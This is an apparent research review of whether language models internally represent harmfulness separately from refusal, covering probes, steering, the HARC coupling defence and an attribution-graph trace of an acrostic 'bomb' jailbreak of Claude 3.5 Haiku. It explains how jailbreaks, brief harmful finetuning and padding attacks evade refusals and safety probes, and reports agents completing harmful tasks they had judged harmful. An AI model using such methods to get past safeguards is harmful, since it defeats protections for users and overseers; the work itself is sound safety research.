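Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score is a candidate for such a probe. It correctly classified as harmless 100%, 78.5% and 91.6% of the XSTest questions that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, respectively, had needlessly refused. Its false alarm rates were well below those Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and training data, read the hidden state at different places and built their classifiers differently.

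Zhao and colleagues emphasise reading from the last token of the instruction. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2, directions from that token also changed the models' own judgements of harm more than directions from neighbouring tokens. But reading from that position is not enough to make a probe generalise. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) also used the last token of the user's message, training each probe on all but one of 18 datasets, which together held about 105,000 prompts, and testing it on the one left out. With HarmBench left out, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected only 42.8% of its prompts.

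The figure for HarmBench was 65% at the last token of the template. This is unsurprising if that position mostly reflects refusal, because a probe can find plainly harmful requests by detecting the coming refusal. On a dataset of emails with planted instructions, the order reversed, with 71% at the end of the user's message and 29% at the end of the template. No single position was best for every kind of attack.

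The type of classifier probably matters less. Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network on Gemma 3 4B, and both scored about as low on the cleaned prompts, roughly 23% to 30%. Zhao and colleagues' method is simpler than any of these, since it only compares a hidden state with two averages.

A difference of means can transfer well to new sources of malicious prompts if it is computed from varied data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, computed the difference of means between malicious and harmless prompts from all but one source, then used it to distinguish the malicious prompts in the remaining source from a shared pool of harmless ones. The AUROC was 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 for Qwen 3.5 9B, but only 0.74 for Gemma 4 12B.

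A single reading can misleadingly suggest that Gemma has no common representation of malicious input. The directions from its separate sources were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. But when David and Fomin added a short text after the user's message and took the reading at the end of that text, the AUROC rose to about 0.93, whatever the text was about. With texts that asked the model to classify the message, the similarity between the directions rose to 0.90.

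In Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort messages into "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin take this as an answer to the worry about trigger words, because the A/B instruction contains no attack vocabulary. The result shows that the gain didn't come from the instruction's vocabulary, but it only partly answers the worry, because the prompts themselves still contained whatever alarming words they had before. David and Fomin explicitly decline to claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

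Wang and colleagues' XSTest result probably differs from Zhao and colleagues' mainly because of the training data. Zhao and colleagues' harmless average already included XSTest questions that the models had accepted, so their method had a reference point for innocent uses of alarming words. On ToxicChat, the same method detected only 31.7% of unsafe messages with Llama 3 and 34.0% with Qwen2. Its failures on another dataset largely disappeared after they added a small number of relevant examples.

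Researchers could test this inexpensively by retraining Wang and colleagues' classifier with some of the XSTest questions among its harmless examples, keeping the models and token position the same. If false alarms on the remaining questions fell to the level in Zhao and colleagues' study, the training data would explain most of the difference between the studies.

Even probes trained on varied data can perform worse on new datasets. Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could easily have learned to recognize the source of a prompt instead of its intent.

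However, Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. Removing the 14 features that depended most clearly on particular datasets lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could substitute for them, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. An AUROC of 0.912 is far above chance, so malicious prompts from different datasets share something that a probe can detect. That shared property need not be harm, since Fomin's malicious prompts include attempts to extract a hidden password as well as planted instructions and requests for dangerous information.

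### Probes in deployed models

Developers have tested probes on larger models and under more varied conditions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks from the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test data include harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled them.

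| Classifier | False alarms on look-alike questions | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 11.41% | 13.69% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 6.71% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 14.09% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 6.71% | 16.01% |

A probe that only detected the topic of hacking couldn't keep both error rates this low. The training data also included look-alike questions, and even the simple probe's false alarm rate was far below those in Wang and colleagues' XSTest results. Although the subject and the models differ, this fits the explanation that training data matter most. Asking a model directly was also an imperfect standard, which is a reason not to rely too much on Wang and colleagues' near-perfect scores. Still, the harmless questions and the attacks may differ in phrasing, for instance by asking how a past attack worked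 rather than how to carry one out, and the probes could be using that difference.

Kramár and colleagues also provide a clear example of a probe failing even though the information was there. Their simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts made up mostly of harmless code. Another linear probe, trained in the same way, used the highest value of a running average over the tokens and missed only 1.73% of these attacks. The hidden states near the harmful request carried a usable signal, but averaging over the whole prompt diluted it. The change in scoring also raised the rate of false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

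Anthropic has reported that a probe can perform nearly as well as separate classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states from all layers. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. They set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The separate classifiers' errors overlapped more with each other than with the probe's errors.

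This result could mean that the hidden states contain information about harm that the other classifiers miss, or only that the probe uses different cues. It is better evidence about practical value than about representation. Ordinary conversations seldom concern nerve agents or enriched uranium, so a probe could do well on this test largely by detecting the topic.

### What a decisive test would need

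A convincing test of whether a probe detects harm needs pairs of prompts that are worded similarly but differ in harmfulness, as well as pairs that are equally harmful but worded differently. The "bomb" and "bread" prompts are a partial test, but the word that changes is itself a sign of harm, so a probe could pass by learning a list of dangerous words.

A better test would make the harm depend on context. For example, two conversations could end with the same question about opening a lock, but in one the user has said earlier that they live in the flat, and in the other that they have never been inside. The remark about never having been inside should also appear in a harmless conversation, such as one about finding the fire exit before a first visit. If the whole set is balanced like this, no word or phrase predicts the label. Wang and colleagues' word-counting classifier provides a simple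 check, since it should score about 50% on a balanced set even after training on similar examples.

Researchers should also test the probe on whole types of attack that were left out of its training data, not only on left-out datasets, because two datasets can contain the same type of attack in similar language. They should repeat the test on several models, because the results can differ between them. When Fomin left out a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of them, and the one for Qwen 3.5 2B detected none. Researchers should report both AUROC and error rates at a fixed threshold, to distinguish a poor probe direction from a misplaced threshold.

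Testing probes in several languages would help show whether they rely on vocabulary. Wang and colleagues used mainly English data, which they list as a limitation. If a probe trained only on English prompts could sort matched pairs in Arabic or Korean, it could hardly be relying on English words or sentence patterns. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might not process the other language well enough to represent the harm.

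For that reason, researchers should also ask the model about every pair directly, in a separate run, and focus on the pairs it judges correctly. If a probe can sort those pairs from the hidden states of the plain request, the states carry information about harm beyond wording, and steering can then test whether the model uses it. If probes at many layers and positions all fail on those pairs, the model may work out the harm only when asked. A jailbreak prompt doesn't normally include that question, so such a model could comply without having represented the harm.

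## What happens when the harmfulness signal is changed

A probe may detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first records harm perfectly, but the later layers use only the second to determine whether the model refuses. A probe on the first entry would always be right, but erasing that entry wouldn't change any answers. Only an intervention such as steering can show whether the model uses a signal.

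*SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that run only some of their layers for each token, shows that a strong harmfulness signal does not guarantee a refusal. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. But in two examples that the probe strongly identified as harmful, a single decision to run or skip a later layer determined whether the model refused.

As Zhao and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction. Later studies often assumed that this direction represented harmfulness. If it did, weakening it would make a model treat a request as harmless, and there would be no separate harm signal to test.

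### Steering harmless requests

Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests that the models accepted and added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states at one layer. In Llama 3, the refusal rate at the most effective layer for each direction reached 94% with the harmfulness direction (layer 9) and 100% with the refusal direction (layer 11). In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. They suggest that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but is sometimes not enough on its own to cause it.

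The two directions are quite different geometrically. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was about 0.1, whereas the refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.57 with requests the model refused and −0.14 with those it accepted. The overlap is small but probably not due to chance, since two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama 2 7B's hidden states rarely have a similarity above 0.05.

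These refusals don't establish what the harmfulness direction represents. Adding the direction might make the model treat the request as harmful and therefore refuse, or it might make words like "Sorry" more likely in some other way.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed a task to distinguish these explanations, in which a model that considers a request harmful should give an agreeable-sounding answer. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. One harmless request was about how to "kill the lights" in a room, so the correct reply was "No".

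Adding either kind of direction should therefore cause refusals on ordinary prompts. On inverted prompts, a direction that represents harm should produce "Certainly", while one that only promotes the language of refusal should produce "No". The table shows the results for harmless requests. The percentages are for Llama 3, and the answers to the inverted question are the general pattern in Qwen2 and Llama 3.

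| Direction added | Ordinary prompt | Followed by the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Up to 94% refusals | Answers shift to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Up to 100% refusals | Answers mostly stay "No" |

A change in how the model assesses the request explains both results for the harmfulness direction. If the direction promoted negative words, it should have strengthened the "No" answers, and if it promoted affirmative words, it shouldn't have caused refusals on ordinary prompts. Subtracting the direction from harmful requests had the opposite effect, changing "Certainly" to "No".

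The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. The model was already answering "No", so adding a direction that promotes "No" could hide a small increase in judged harm. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests is more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly". Taken literally, this answer means that a harmless request could cause harm. It is hard to see how removing a harm signal could produce that answer, but removing a tendency towards negative replies easily could.

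Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template tokens at the end. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers about harmful requests when they added it only to the earlier tokens. That restricted test is the fairer comparison because it uses the same tokens for both directions, and the harmfulness direction did change the model's judgement there.

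The placement of the harmfulness direction is also evidence that the model uses the signal. Steering altered the states of the request but did not directly alter the tokens of the question, so the answer could change only if later processing used those altered states. This meets the requirement that a representation affect later computation, at least when a model answers a question about harm.

The wording of the question didn't seem to matter much, since asking whether the request encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards gave similar results. But small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request, so Zhao and colleagues used different wording for different models. That is understandable, but they could have chosen the wording that gave the clearest result.

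A larger gap is that these experiments steered ordinary requests, not successful jailbreaks. If a persuasive rewrite works because it lowers the harm signal, restoring the signal should make the model refuse. Steering a question about lights makes this prediction more plausible but doesn't test it.

### Changing the behaviour and leaving the signal

Zhao and colleagues finetuned a model to accept harmful requests, using at most 400 examples. Its harmfulness scores stayed almost the same, so the harm signal alone is not enough to produce refusal.

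The training method made this outcome more likely because it penalised errors only in the answers, so nothing directly pushed the model to represent the requests differently. Much longer or broader training might still have changed the harm signal.

The refusal direction also survived finetuning surprisingly well. Zhao and colleagues took the difference in activations at the last template token between harmless requests and harmful requests that the finetuned model accepted. Adding this difference to new harmless requests still made the model refuse them at high rates, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Because the model accepted both groups of requests, the last token seems to carry more than the decision to accept or refuse, as in the vision-language study. It may also carry some information about harm, or a leftover refusal signal too weak to affect the answer.

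### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection that finetuning can break. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), finetunes a model so that harmful prompts produce both signals and harmless prompts produce neither. For a harmful prompt at a given layer, the penalty is

$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

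where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the last template token and the refusal direction. The target $m$ is 0.5. If a persona prompt had a harm similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1, the first term would be 0 and the second 0.4, so training would push the refusal signal up. A similar penalty applies to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The training also includes examples of refusals, and a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original.

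Averaged over four types of jailbreak, the attack success score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B (4.67-fold) and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen 2.5 7B (4.75-fold). The scores are averages of a judge model's ratings, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, so a score of 0.092 doesn't mean that 9.2% of attacks succeeded.

The coupled models became less likely to refuse harmless requests. Their rate of needless refusals on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. When Chua and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen only to imitate refusals, the rates rose to 23.9% and 33.9%. The coupled models were evidently better at telling which requests to refuse, since a model that refused everything would also score well against attacks but would refuse harmless requests too.

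But coupling produced only part of the reduction in attack success. The table shows the average score over three of the attacks as parts of the method were added.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusal examples and the term preserving harmless answers | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, plus coupling | 0.120 | 0.173 |

About 70% of Llama's improvement and half of Qwen's came before the two signals were coupled, so the 4.67-fold and 4.75-fold reductions overstate the evidence that the coupling itself protects the model.

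The "coupling" formula also doesn't require refusal to depend on harm. It adds a penalty for a weak harm signal to a separate penalty for a weak refusal signal, so the model can reduce either penalty on its own. Raising the refusal signal alone might have worked as well. Chua and colleagues compared coupling at the prompt with coupling during the answer, but they didn't test the harm and refusal terms separately. Their result fits the view that jailbreaks exploit a weak connection between harm and refusal, but it doesn't show that this connection is the cause.

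Code disguise prompts produced little of either signal in the original models, and coupling reduced the success score for this attack only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. For persuasive rewrites, the Llama score fell from 0.655 to 0.010. If the training mostly strengthens the response to an existing harm signal, it should help least where that signal is weak or absent.

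Chua and colleagues' more specific explanation is that the coupling penalty has almost no gradient (the slope that determines how training adjusts the model) when a hidden state is at right angles to both directions. That doesn't follow from their formula, because cosine similarity changes fastest with angle at right angles, so the penalty should push strongly on such a state. The simpler explanation is that the training data didn't contain the code-disguised test prompts, and nothing else led the model to connect them with harm.

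Finetuning on about 160 harmful examples removed the added protection and returned the Llama model to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it did for a model trained only on refusal examples. As in the earlier finetuning result, a small amount of training was enough to change how a model responds to harmful requests.

### Interventions guided by non-linear probes

Steering assumes that a property varies along a straight line. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether more flexible probes would give better control. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token whether each attempt would succeed. They then used the probes to alter the hidden states of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

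With a linear probe, they moved every hidden state by a fixed amount along the probe's direction. With a non-linear probe, they adjusted each state in small steps to move the probe's output towards a target value. They tested both methods on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and limited the strength of the changes so that the models still performed about as well on a general knowledge test. Without intervention, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average.

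| Probe guiding the change | Compliance when pushed towards complying | Compliance when pushed towards refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |

The small neural network was clearly the most effective guide for both increasing and reducing compliance. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the features behind successful jailbreaks are non-linear. However, the transformer probe is also non-linear, and it was worse than the linear probe at increasing compliance. The small network also had an advantage unrelated to whether the features are linear, because its method adjusted the size of the change for each hidden state, while the linear method used the same change everywhere. The comparison would have been fairer if the linear method's step size had been adjusted in the same way.

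These probes also predict whether an attack will succeed rather than whether a request is harmful. Changing the signal therefore shows that the signal affects compliance, but it doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm.

The probes were much less accurate on jailbreak methods left out of their training data. Average accuracy on the left-out method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the probe, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different jailbreaks work through different features. They acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

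### Unnatural states

Steering can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. At the last instruction token, adding the harmfulness direction to the average harmless state gives the average harmful state, so the change there is fairly natural. But Zhao and colleagues also added the same vector to the request's other tokens, where harmful and harmless requests may normally differ in another way or hardly at all. The model might then respond oddly for reasons unrelated to harm.

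A standard check is to add random directions of the same size, because steering in any direction can change a model's behavior. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models along a direction for pain, and in one experiment offered the model a real off-switch and a sham one. The model pressed the sham switch again more often than the real one, by 58 percentage points under the pain direction and 52 points under a random direction. Most of what looked like an attempt to find relief therefore came from steering itself.

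Zhao and colleagues don't report a test with random directions. However, adding the harmfulness direction moved answers towards "Certainly" and subtracting it moved them towards "No", which is some evidence that the effect isn't just general disruption. Disruption might push a model towards one answer, but it shouldn't push in opposite directions depending on the sign. Directions from neighbouring tokens were also less effective. Random directions would still be a useful check on the 94% refusal rate, because a model might refuse simply because the disruption has made its input unintelligible.

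### Judgements that a model makes only when asked

Unlike a jailbreak, the reply inversion task includes a question about harm, so it may prompt a judgement that the model wouldn't otherwise make or act on.

*SEAM* (2026) measured this difference in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents had to complete tasks such as confirming a form, and a note on one of the pages could make the action harmful. Each harmful task had a matching harmless version. In separate runs, the same models saw the same pages and had to answer "PROCEED" or "STOP". Models that reasoned before answering chose "STOP" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. As agents, they still carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and in 81–89% of those cases they had answered "STOP" in the separate runs.

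Some agents mentioned the danger in their reasoning before they confirmed the action, so a failure to recognise danger can't explain every case. These agents faced no jailbreak attack, but the results show that a model's answers when questioned can be a misleading guide to what it does.

This objection weakens the reply inversion task less than it first seems to. Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from plain requests with no question attached, so the models were already computing something that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the question showed what that signal does when a model has to judge harm. It is still uncertain whether the signal does the same thing when the model only has to answer the request. The refusals on ordinary prompts suggest that it does in Llama 3, but the evidence for the other two models is weaker.

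### One direction or several concepts

Harmfulness directions differ between categories of harm, so their average may combine concepts that a model treats separately. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen2 by subtracting the directions for different categories from its representations of requests involving hate, harassment and violence, then asking the model whether the requests were harmful. Subtracting the direction from the same category changed every answer to "No". The direction from adult content had the same effect, but the one from political campaigning changed only 32% of the answers. The average direction over all categories changed 52%.

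Treating harmfulness as a single direction is a convenient simplification. An attack could suppress a model's signal for one kind of harm without affecting the others, and restoring the average signal might not correct the resulting error.

A category direction could also represent a topic more than its harmfulness. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) used category-specific signals to steer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on harmless prompts. Some signals made the models judge the prompts as more harmful, while others mainly conveyed the topic. Signals that increased judged harm more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.81 and 0.82 in the three models, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But there were exceptions, and the rankings of categories by refusal in Llama and Qwen agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59. These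 results are good evidence that judged harm and refusal are connected but distinct.

Refusal seems to have several components too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found eleven refusal directions that differed geometrically but had similar effects when used for steering. Removing any one of them transferred poorly to other kinds of refusal, but a mixture of them worked broadly. The directions shared many underlying features, which would explain why a single direction can look sufficient in some experiments.

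### Newer and larger models

The closest later experiments support a separation between recognizing harm and refusing, but the strength of the connection varies between models. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) steered models along a "recognition axis" intended to control whether they interpret an input as harmful. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, more than 93% of the harmful interpretations this induced led to refusal. Elsewhere, it found that without the attention heads (separate units within an attention module) that carry the refusal signal, even a very large increase along the recognition axis caused no refusal. Recognition can evidently be closely tied to refusal in a model and still depend on separate components to produce it.

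Other recent work adopts the distinction without testing it again, so it doesn't count as replication. For instance, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reads its directions from the template tokens in Gemma 2 9B because Zhao and colleagues located refusal there.

The main evidence from larger models comes from coupling. Chua and colleagues applied HARC to two larger models, and the average attack success score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Code disguise was again the most resistant attack, with scores of 0.242 and 0.438 after training. Unlike the smaller models, both refused somewhat more harmless requests on XSTest than before, so part of the gain may reflect a greater readiness to refuse. The results for the larger models also don't show what refusal training achieved without coupling. Repeating the reply inversion task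 on a 70-billion-parameter model would test more directly whether Zhao and colleagues' finding holds at that size.

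## One attack traced step by step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering can show that a signal affects a model's answer, but not how the model computes that signal from a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of that computation for one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in an innocent phrase, and asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spell. The model writes the word, gives one sentence of dangerous information, and then refuses to continue.

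### How an attribution graph works

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's MLP modules using 30 million features. Only a small share of these are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the start of a new sentence. Roughly, at one layer and token, the MLP's output becomes

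$$m = \sum_i a_i d_i + e,$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the vector that the feature contributes, and $e$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers keep $e$ in the calculation as an "error node" so that the total matches the original model, but they can't interpret it.

An attribution graph shows how active features affect each other and the output for one prompt and one output token. Suppose a feature for harmful requests receives 3 units of input from a weapons feature, 1 unit from a feature for questions and 4 units from error nodes. The weapons feature would be the largest interpretable cause, but the half of the input that comes from error nodes would be unexplained. To make the graph manageable, the researchers remove links with little influence and group related features by hand.

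Because the graph describes the replacement model, it only provides hypotheses about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues test these by suppressing or activating features in Haiku itself. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included an intermediate step for Texas. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They give the most weight to changes in the output like this one, because their method guarantees that some internal effects will agree with the graph.

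Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also took the attention patterns from the original model as given, so their graphs can't show why the model retrieved information from one part of the prompt and not another.

The hidden-word attack is hard to analyze with this method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists among its limitations that error nodes tend to dominate the graphs for obfuscated prompts, and that it is harder to explain why a model didn't do something, such as refuse, than why it did. The researchers chose this attack because tracing it revealed something interesting, so it is an example of what can happen rather than a typical jailbreak.

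### How Haiku refuses a direct request

When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which lead to features for dangerous weapon requests and then for harmful requests in general. The harmful-request features promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

Lindsey and colleagues separated some of these steps using a request to advertise two cleaning products together. Each product is acceptable alone, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. Haiku normally refuses the request. When the researchers suppressed the features for that danger, Haiku wrote the advertisement and added a warning only later. When they suppressed the general harmful-request features instead, it wrote a public safety warning. So Haiku can use the information that a topic is dangerous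 without classifying the request as harmful, and this distinction matters for the jailbreak.

The harmful-request features respond mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. They receive input from features for particular dangers, which respond mostly in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning connects them to a general category of harmful requests. Weng and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models supports this explanation.

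### Writing the word without representing it

In the jailbreak, Haiku's first output token is the complete hidden word. The graph suggests that Haiku wrote it without first decoding the message and representing its meaning. Separate groups of features extract the first letters of the words in the phrase, and each group promotes output tokens with its letter in the right place. Lindsey and colleagues found no point at which Haiku combined the letters into a representation of the word before writing it.

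As a toy example, suppose three groups of features each add 2 to the score of every token that matches their letter. A token that matches all three letters scores 6, and one that matches only the first scores 2. Language models convert scores to probabilities exponentially, so the full match is about 55 times ($e^{6-2}$) as likely. The correct word can therefore be the most likely output even if no internal state represents it.

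Haiku's mistakes fit this account. It nearly always got the first three letters right, but had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word after that. A model that had already identified a common word would be less likely to misspell it. The features for the final letter also didn't promote the correct word in the graph, which surprised the researchers.

The same method gave the opposite result in a medical case, where Haiku had to choose which further symptom to ask a pregnant patient about. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, takes the resulting graph as evidence that Haiku reached its answer through an understanding-like route and not a superficial one. The paper notes that the graph is only approximate and justifies trust only for that type of case. Haiku answered both prompts correctly, so a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model represented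 the meaning behind it.

The evidence that Haiku didn't represent the hidden word is partly that no feature for it was found. But the replacement model may have lacked such a feature, or the word may have been represented in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues also found faint traces of harm before the answer began. A feature that responds most strongly to making weapons was active on the request to "make one", but it also responds more weakly to making other things.

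### Why the answer continues and then stops

Once Haiku has written the word, it can process it like any other text. Features for bombs in general and for requests for instructions become active, but they mostly fail to activate the harmful-request features. Haiku produces the next few words mainly through copying and simple grammar, restating the request as "To make a bomb". The table shows how the features' activity changes during the answer, with percentages relative to their activity when the user asks directly.

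| Point in the exchange | Features for making a bomb | Features for harmful requests or refusal | What Haiku usually does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | No clear signal | Two at about 2%, a less specific one at 30% | Writes the hidden word |
| After the hidden word | Inactive, though general bomb features are active | Two at about 30% and 10% | Restates the request |
| After restating the request | About 80% | Active | Continues, with about a 5% chance of refusing |
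| End of the first sentence | Active on the restated request | Active | Refuses |

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that Haiku has identified the topic but hasn't combined it with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature at the hidden word, at ten times the strength it later reached in the restated request. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. They then tried features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally. Refusal did not become the most likely response at any strength, although its probability rose from almost nothing to 6%, and Haiku sometimes refused earlier than it otherwise would have.

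This comparison is the best evidence in the case, because general disruption would probably have had similar effects for both kinds of feature. But a tenfold increase is far outside the normal range, and the experiment doesn't show why the model failed to combine the topic with the request. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the failure to the attention heads, which their graphs don't explain.

After Haiku restates the request, its features for making a bomb are almost as active as they were for the direct question, and its harmful-request features are active too, so ignorance no longer explains its behaviour. Yet the model usually continues. One word later, about 30% of completions still avoid the dangerous details. Further into the sentence, almost none do, and at several points the probability of continuing the list of ingredients exceeds 99%.

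Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to normally useful features that favour grammatical and consistent text. The exact wording of the phrase also matters. When they replaced one word with another starting with the same letter, Haiku refused with high probability just after restating the request. Both versions had the same hidden word and request, so misinterpreting the request can't easily explain why one worked better.

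Once Haiku finishes the sentence, it can begin a refusal without breaking the grammar. In the graph, features for a new sentence combine with the harmful-request features to promote "However", which begins the refusal. Other refusal features suppress "However" and promote "I", a competing way to begin the refusal.

The researchers tested the role of the new-sentence features by setting them to zero. When they held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly refused directly instead of first writing "However". When they let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply. The new-sentence features therefore seem to permit refusal mainly by changing what the model attends to, a part of the computation that the graph leaves out. Consistent with this, the attack was somewhat more effective in a behavioural test when the answer contained no sentence breaks.

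Chua and colleagues thought the harm signal usually returned too late to change an answer. In Haiku, it led to a refusal, but only after the model had given some dangerous information.

### A false belief or a missing one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the attack as "first tricking the model into starting to give dangerous instructions 'without realizing it'". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as having "unwittingly spelled out" the word. Both descriptions suggest that the model lacked information rather than that it had a false belief.

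Deception requires a state that can be false, a prompt that makes it false, and an answer that the false state explains. Haiku probably has states that can be false, since its features for familiar names can wrongly indicate that it knows an answer. But none of the features in the jailbreak graph seems to misrepresent the request. At the end of the prompt, Haiku represents a task about first letters and a request for instructions, both of which the prompt contains. It doesn't represent what the instructions are for. Lindsey and colleagues report no feature marking the request as harmless, so Haiku seems to have been ignorant of the harm rather than mistaken about it.

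Haiku's answer doesn't show that it judged the request harmless. A spam filter that crashes before it processes an email also lets the email through, without classifying it as legitimate. A low harm score wouldn't distinguish a request judged harmless from one that was never assessed.

The missing representation seems to explain why Haiku begins to answer, because supplying it can make the model refuse. It doesn't explain why Haiku finishes the sentence, because the harm features are already active by then. Of the competing descriptions of an attack, the case fits "not comprehending" at first and "overridden" a few words later. The parts that Lindsey and colleagues could read don't contain a false state, though one could still be hidden in the error nodes.

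"Tricked" also has a looser everyday meaning that better fits the start of the answer. Children trick each other into spelling rude words aloud, and the victim needn't have any false belief about the letters. The victim probably does believe the game is innocent, however, and the tracing shows no sign of a similar belief in Haiku. It seems fair to say the prompt tricked Haiku into writing the word, if that only means Haiku wrote the word without first representing it, but it is much less accurate to say the prompt tricked Haiku into finishing the sentence.

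### A similar attack that fails

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a closely related prompt in "Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak", part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The prompt spells out the word with spaces between the letters, and Haiku refuses it. They had expected its refusal rate to fall between those of the direct request and the successful attack, but Haiku seemed to refuse it more often than the direct request.

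The graph also differed from the other two. Haiku assembled the letters into the concept of a bomb, which activated the harmful-request features. But Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence. If "make" hardly matters, Haiku should still refuse when the user asks how to detect a bomb, which is a harmless question. The table shows the results of testing this prediction.

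| How the word appears | User asks how to make one | User asks how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refuses | Answers |
| Spelled with spaces | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden in first letters | Begins to answer, then refuses | Answers |

The middle row suggests that Haiku can refuse without representing a request to make a bomb. If so, the absence of that representation isn't enough to explain why Haiku complies in the successful attack. Chen and Lindsey couldn't identify what caused the refusal, because most of the inputs to the early harmful-request features came from error nodes. They speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this. A model trained this way could respond to signs of an attack without identifying what the user is asking for.

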